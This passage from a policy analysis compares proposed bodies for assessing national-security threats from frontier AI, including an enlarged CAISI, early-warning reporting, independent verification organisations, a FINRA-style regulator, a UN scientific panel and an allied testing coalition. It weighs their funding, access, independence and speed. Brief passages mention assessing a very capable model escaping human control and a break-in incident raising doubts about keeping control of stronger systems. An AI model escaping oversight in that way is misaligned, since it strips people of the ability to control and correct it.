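4. Who can edit or suppress its text?
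5. Who checks its accuracy?
6. Who must respond to it?

Some of these bodies would write threat assessments themselves, while others would supply test results, company reports or audits for an assessor to use.

### Enlarging what the government already has

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes turning CAISI into a much larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI's budget would rise from $10 million a year to between $67 million and $155 million, and setting up the centre would cost another $155 million to $275 million. The memo argues that companies' own reports and occasional consultations can't give the government the independent, continuous assessments it needs.

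Part of the money would pay for computers that could withstand attacks by a foreign state. Some tests require a model's weights, and the centre couldn't hold them safely without such computers, because a collection of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies. The system could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would take a long time to build.

A law would make the director the principal AI-risk adviser to the president and the National Security Council, which coordinates US security policy. If intelligence indicated an imminent or critical risk, the director could submit a threat assessment to the President's Daily Brief, a secret summary of the most important intelligence. The director could also call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

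Having one official run the tests, judge the threat and advise the president on the response would fix the problem Gladstone's founders met at their early briefings, where officials said the risks were another team's job. But it would also create the kind of conflict of interest that RAND risked by helping to draft Biden's executive order on AI.

The memo includes some protection against this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would review the centre after three years, the National Academies would study its scientific rigour, and Congress would receive risk assessments every year. These reviews could expose poor methods, but they might do so only long after a president had acted on a mistaken warning. The plan also gives the centre no right to publish. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, and it could have done so just as easily if CAISI's budget had been fifteen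 times as large.

Congress could instead reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of advice on technology until it closed in 1995. Supporters argue that legislators shouldn't have to depend on agencies and lobbyists to understand technology. The halt at CAISI strengthens their case, because most legislators can't learn much from evaluations that the executive branch keeps to itself.

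The main objection to reopening the Office of Technology Assessment is that it would duplicate existing work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments for Congress. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study Congress had requested, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reopening the old office. Supporters can reply that GAO is mainly an audit agency, while the old office set out policy options under a board of legislators from both parties. That would be an advantage, but a new office would also need guaranteed access to secret test results. Otherwise it would mostly review the same published evidence as everyone else.

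### Getting information to people who can act on it

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written before President Trump returned to office, aims to give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely known. Suppose a developer finds that a new model can discover and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems. The system would work like this:

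1. The developer reports the finding to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
2. The bureau decides how urgent the report is and passes it to the lead agency for that kind of threat, in this case the cybersecurity agency CISA.
3. CISA checks the finding with a working group of agencies, companies and civil society organisations.
4. CISA arranges for the developer and the companies that run critical infrastructure to use the model to find flaws in their own systems and repair them.

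These reports should arrive before anyone has misused the model, unlike incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report. According to the memo, this requirement would probably cover only a few companies. Other companies and independent researchers could report voluntarily.

Companies may object that compulsory reports could expose their trade secrets and invite regulation. According to the memo, however, the system wouldn't restrict what companies do, and Congress could exempt the reports from public records requests.

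Funding is a bigger problem. The office that received the reports would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That would pay for sorting them, but not for the laboratory trial that may be needed to find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. The working groups would therefore need their own funding.

The memo warned that a new administration might overturn the executive order under which the bureau already received such reports, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation strengthens the memo's case for a law but removes one of the main reasons for choosing the bureau. The memo's alternatives include the institute that became CAISI, which companies might trust more because it doesn't regulate them.

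Information in the early-warning system would flow mostly from developers to the government. It would flow both ways in the AI Threat Fusion Center proposed in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* by Hersman (2026), who used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Companies can see suspicious requests and know what their models can do, but they may need an intelligence agency to tell them that a customer works for a foreign weapons programme. The agency can't see what the customer asked the model, so it needs that information from the company.

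Hersman would start with biological risks, because companies and agencies already have better-developed ways to share information about cyber attacks. She points to the dispute in June 2026 over two Anthropic models, when the company and the government lacked shared facts and improvised the rules. Anthropic restored access to both models on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government.

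Current law discourages companies from sharing information. A developer that passes on findings about weapons may break export control rules, and rivals that pool information may face antitrust complaints. A formal centre could specify who may receive which information, and Congress could protect companies that share it in good faith. Only a small group of US citizens would get full clearance, so the centre would have to write less secret versions of its material for other company staff.

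To persuade companies to take part, Hersman would give them a share in governing the centre and forbid the government to use what they report for punitive regulation or law enforcement. These terms are the plan's biggest weakness. A developer could report a dangerous failure knowing that officials couldn't use the report to penalise it, while its representatives helped run the centre that judged how serious the failure was. Hersman argues that companies won't share much unless they trust the centre and get something in return. That argument is persuasive for intelligence about foreign spies, but much less so for evidence of a company's own negligence. The ban on punitive use would be easier to defend if it covered only the intelligence about spies.

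### Putting a checker outside the agency or the company

Under EO 14409, the NSA director helps set the standard and then applies it. The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists responds to this by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, such as those run by MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

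An extra assessor adds time and cost, but according to the proposal these centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. The proposal is weaker on independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centres named in the proposal. The NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres may be independent of developers, but they depend on the department whose work they would be checking. A centre sponsored by the Energy Department would be a safer choice.

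Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have no such tie to the Pentagon. An IVO is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its supporters want to end the arrangement in which developers choose their own testers and control what they see. Kalkar and colleagues suggest detailed rules:

- Before testing, the IVO records what it wants to find out and what evidence it needs, and an oversight body decides whether the request is reasonable.
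- If the company refuses a request, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
- The IVO can conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company can't pass by withholding information.
- The company can repair a fault or dispute a finding, and a second group of evaluators examines disputes about the substance.
- The public gets a short statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits, while the oversight body gets the full report.

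Each of an IVO's findings would apply only to one version of a system in one setting. The IVO also wouldn't study who wants to misuse a model, so its report could be used as evidence in a threat assessment but couldn't replace one.

Kalkar and colleagues cite critics who worry about a "monoculture" because many evaluators share friends, professional networks and opinions with developers' staff. In response, Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests, explicit neutrality rules and teams from a wider range of professions. The tests could show that evaluators are competent, but not whether they question beliefs shared by everyone they know. Recruiting from more professions would probably help more.

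In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that such a body could work but argues for several changes.

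This proposal would split the work into three parts. Only funders outside the AI industry could pay for writing the standards, but companies could pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. RAND, for example, could supply expertise in national security, and a civil liberties group could supply expertise in rights. Companies would have to promise money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Before its first secret finding, the body would decide which results go to the public, the developer and cleared officials. Allied governments and public-interest groups would also have seats.

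The main objection to industry funding, which Nguyen and colleagues raise themselves, is that it could repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues think the public members' interests can drift. The split they propose would protect the standards better than board seats alone, but it still needs rich donors with no stake in the outcome, who may be hard to find. RAND's AI research received $27 million from a donor with firm views about AI risk, so money from outside the industry isn't necessarily neutral.

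*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body that would ask developers who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. The body wouldn't test models. Each answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number and a way of stopping the system that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. The paper argues that outsiders can currently warn most developers but can't stop them, and that vague promises hide this.

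The term sheet gives the body five to seven members, none of them from an organisation under review. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A company would see the judgement before publication and could add a response, but couldn't change the text. If no developer or investment fund had taken part after two years, the body would close.

Developers and investors would fund the body through a levy, and none could supply more than 20% of the money. The body would therefore need at least five contributors. If it had only five, one withdrawal would raise each remaining share from 20% to 25%, so it would need several more to be secure.

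A developer could ignore such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and call their plan a start. They hope customers and investors will ask why a company hasn't answered. They compare the body to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges give public opinions on proposed laws but can't block them. The comparison is a little generous, because a Swedish government that ignores the judges still has to defend its bill in parliament. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of review.

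### One international body or two?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University, proposes two separate processes. The United Nations would lead a broad one involving its member states, while scientists would write a narrower, independent report every year. The case for separating them is that the broad process needs many governments' support, and negotiating with them could make a report on fast-moving risks slow or vague.

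Two reports could contradict each other and compete for the same experts, and a government could quote whichever suited it. The defence of having two is that they would answer different questions. Events have largely followed the plan, with the International AI Safety Report as the narrower track and a new UN panel as the broader one. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, which makes the two less likely to contradict each other but also less useful as checks on each other.

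The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation over the panel's terms, and The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls that negotiation arduous. While it was under way, Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described the task as balancing rigour and legitimacy.

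The panel's selection process was unusually open. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the terms run until February 2029.

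The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and it can also publish shorter briefs. It presents its work at a new forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN officials provide administrative support but can't review or approve the findings. The panel therefore avoids the line-by-line bargaining that governments conduct over IPCC summaries.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports an objection that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. The UN answers that the panel sets no rules and tells no government what to do. Other limits matter more for a threat assessment. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, and its job is to analyse existing research, so it has no right to test an unreleased model or see secret intelligence.

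The UN's AI science panel worked quickly, publishing its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026), which expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) adds that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems.

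On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Its brief appeared about two months after the attack, but after OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts. If they had kept those accounts secret, the panel would have had much less to analyse.

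*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, proposes a much smaller and more secretive group. The American and British testing institutes would form its core and assess two dangers: hostile people or states using the most advanced models, and a very capable model escaping human control. Zelikow and Cuéllar wrote the essay with Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president.

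Zelikow and colleagues expect governments to build and test models designed to do terrible harm. Testing commercial models wouldn't be enough, because a hostile state might train a model on military data that no company has. By building such models themselves, governments could learn what defenders need and which signs would show that an enemy was doing the same. Companies have little commercial reason to do this work and usually lack the necessary intelligence.

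They prefer a small coalition because agreements that try to include every country, such as the treaty banning biological weapons, have a poor record. Even the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Other countries, including China, could join wider groups that discuss safety or oversee the supply of computing hardware. The coalition's evaluators would not regulate companies, and elected governments would decide how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

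The coalition would depend heavily on the companies whose models it judged. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge that governments would gain an interest in those companies' profits and investment. An assessor might then hesitate to publish a finding that hurt a company the government needed. Zelikow and colleagues reply that governments must learn to judge companies' work for themselves, even if they can't repeat all of it. They would also put civilian institutes in charge and impose strict security on the most dangerous experiments. Their reply depends on the institutes being well funded, and the American one is not.

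### The six answers side by side

For the narrow scientific report that Pouget and Dennis propose, the table gives the arrangements of the existing International AI Safety Report.

| Design | Mandate | Money | What it can see | Who can edit or suppress | Who checks accuracy | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISI | Congress | Congress | Models, weights, secret data | Commerce Department and White House | GAO and National Academies | Nobody, though the director can call emergency meetings |
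| FFRDC assessors | Defense Department | Defense Department | Secret tests of cyber capabilities | Defense Department | No separate checker | The agencies that make the final decision |
| Early-warning system | Congress | Congress | Developers' compulsory reports | Commerce Department | Working groups | The lead agency for each threat |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | President or Congress | Government and companies | Intelligence and companies' findings | Government, with companies sharing control | No provision | No provision |
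| Revived technology office | Congress | Congress | Mostly open sources and agency information | Its board of legislators | Outside reviewers | Nobody |
| IVOs | State or federal law | Developers, through a common fund | Evidence in an agreed plan | The company can reply but not delete | Oversight body and a second panel | The company |
| FINRA-style body with Nguyen and colleagues' changes | Undecided | Companies for tools, neutral donors for standards | Released and internal models | Depends on rules set in advance | Other evaluators with the same tools | Undecided |
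| Body that judges developers' answers | Its founders | A levy on developers and investors | The answers it receives | Nobody outside the body | The body publishes its own mistakes | Nobody, but a register shows who hasn't answered |
| Narrow scientific report | Host governments | Host governments | Mostly published research | Its chair and writers | Outside reviewers | Nobody |
| UN panel | General Assembly | UN bodies supply support staff | Published research and outside experts | The panel alone | No outside checker named | Nobody, though governments discuss the report |
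| Allied coalition | US and British governments | Governments | Advanced models and secret intelligence | Member governments | No provision | National authorities decide |

The designers say much more about funding and access than about how to check the assessments' accuracy and who must respond to them. GAO and the National Academies could check whether the enlarged CAISI used sound methods, but the plan doesn't include scoring its past forecasts. The early-warning system and the IVO rules do best on response because they specify who has to deal with a problem. Under most of the other designs, an official who receives a report can ignore it without giving a reason.

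### What each design gives up

The designs would respond differently if a developer discovered that an unreleased model could coach a beginner through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Under the early-warning system, the developer would have to report this to the government, and a working group could start on defences. The fusion centre could find out whether any known group was looking for such help. The enlarged CAISI could test the claim and warn the president. The allied coalition could ask British testers to repeat the testing.

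The FFRDC assessors would not be involved, because EO 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. An IVO that assessed the developer every six months might not examine the model until late summer. The UN panel would probably have to wait until someone published the finding, and a congressional office might spend a year comparing remedies.

The fastest designs are also the most secretive and the closest to the officials in power. Secrecy is reasonable in an emergency, because the developer's finding should stay out of public reports while the model can still cause harm. But officials could also use it to exaggerate or hide a threat, and outsiders would struggle to find out. IVOs and the UN panel are slower, but their findings are harder for one government to suppress. A country would do better with at least one body of each kind than with a single body designed to do both jobs.

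Designers also have to choose how to get evidence from companies. Hersman offers them legal protection and a share of control, Nguyen and colleagues want contracts that last several years, and Kalkar and colleagues would rely on an arbitrator with binding powers. Contracts are faster to arrange than laws, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing an expensive halt to its work could leave its contract or move the work to another country. Legal compulsion is stronger, but companies that fear punishment may write less down and explain less.

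Having different bodies set standards, run tests and check results reduces conflicts of interest, but each extra body needs experts, who are already scarce. If an FFRDC, several IVOs and a national standards body all recruited at once, they would probably take staff from each other and from CAISI. The bodies might then draw on the same small group of people, who would be checking their former colleagues' work. It would be safer to add these bodies gradually and pay for training first.

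An international panel with members from every region would be more widely trusted than a small coalition of governments, but the coalition could use secret evidence. A minister in Kenya or Brazil has more reason to trust such a panel than a secret assessment by the United States and Britain. However, the coalition could know about a threat months before the panel could write about it. The coalition could shorten this delay by giving the panel declassified findings, with enough detail about its methods for the panel to judge them. Without that detail, the panel would be vouching for findings it couldn't check.

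### Which designs have reached a bill, order or budget

IVOs have made the most progress in the United States. Kalkar and colleagues list four states that passed laws on IVOs or similar audits in 2026:

| State | What the law does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lets organisations apply to a state agency for IVO status | Developers don't have to use an IVO |
| Connecticut | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose findings can support a company in civil cases | Taking part is voluntary |
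| Illinois | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Names no authority to approve the auditors |
| Virginia | Lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful | Creates no IVOs |

California has a process for approving checkers but does not require a check, while Illinois requires a check but has no such process. A state that combined the two laws would have most of a working system.

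In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would also protect the IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and this protection would weaken their incentive to be careful. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO with a Commerce Department license. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

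Members of both chambers had already introduced bills to give CAISI a legal basis when the memo on enlarging it appeared. Passing such a bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would be a much smaller step than giving its director a place in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The enlarged centre's budget is also still a proposal.

The early-warning system is further from being built than it was before Trump revoked the order that required reports. The voluntary practices that CAISI and other agencies published in October cover incidents and near-misses, so a developer could follow them without reporting a dangerous capability it had found in a test. No order calls for Hersman's centre either. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to form partnerships with companies to share threat intelligence, but she notes that it does not specifically direct them to create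 such a centre.

EO 14409 does not provide for FFRDC assessors, and the proposal to add them came four months after Trump signed the order. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that in July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan. The accord that companies signed with the White House in September relies on auditors the companies hire themselves, which is the arrangement Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid. No one has yet founded the body that would judge developers' answers.

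In 2019, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart the technology assessment office, but the final spending law did not include the money.

Among the international designs, the UN panel has a General Assembly resolution and has started work, and the narrower scientific report has appeared in two full editions. The American and British institutes had signed a memorandum on working together before Zelikow and colleagues wrote about an allied coalition, so the coalition already had a foundation. The memorandum lets the institutes test models jointly, which is far less than the programme of secret and dangerous research that the essay describes.
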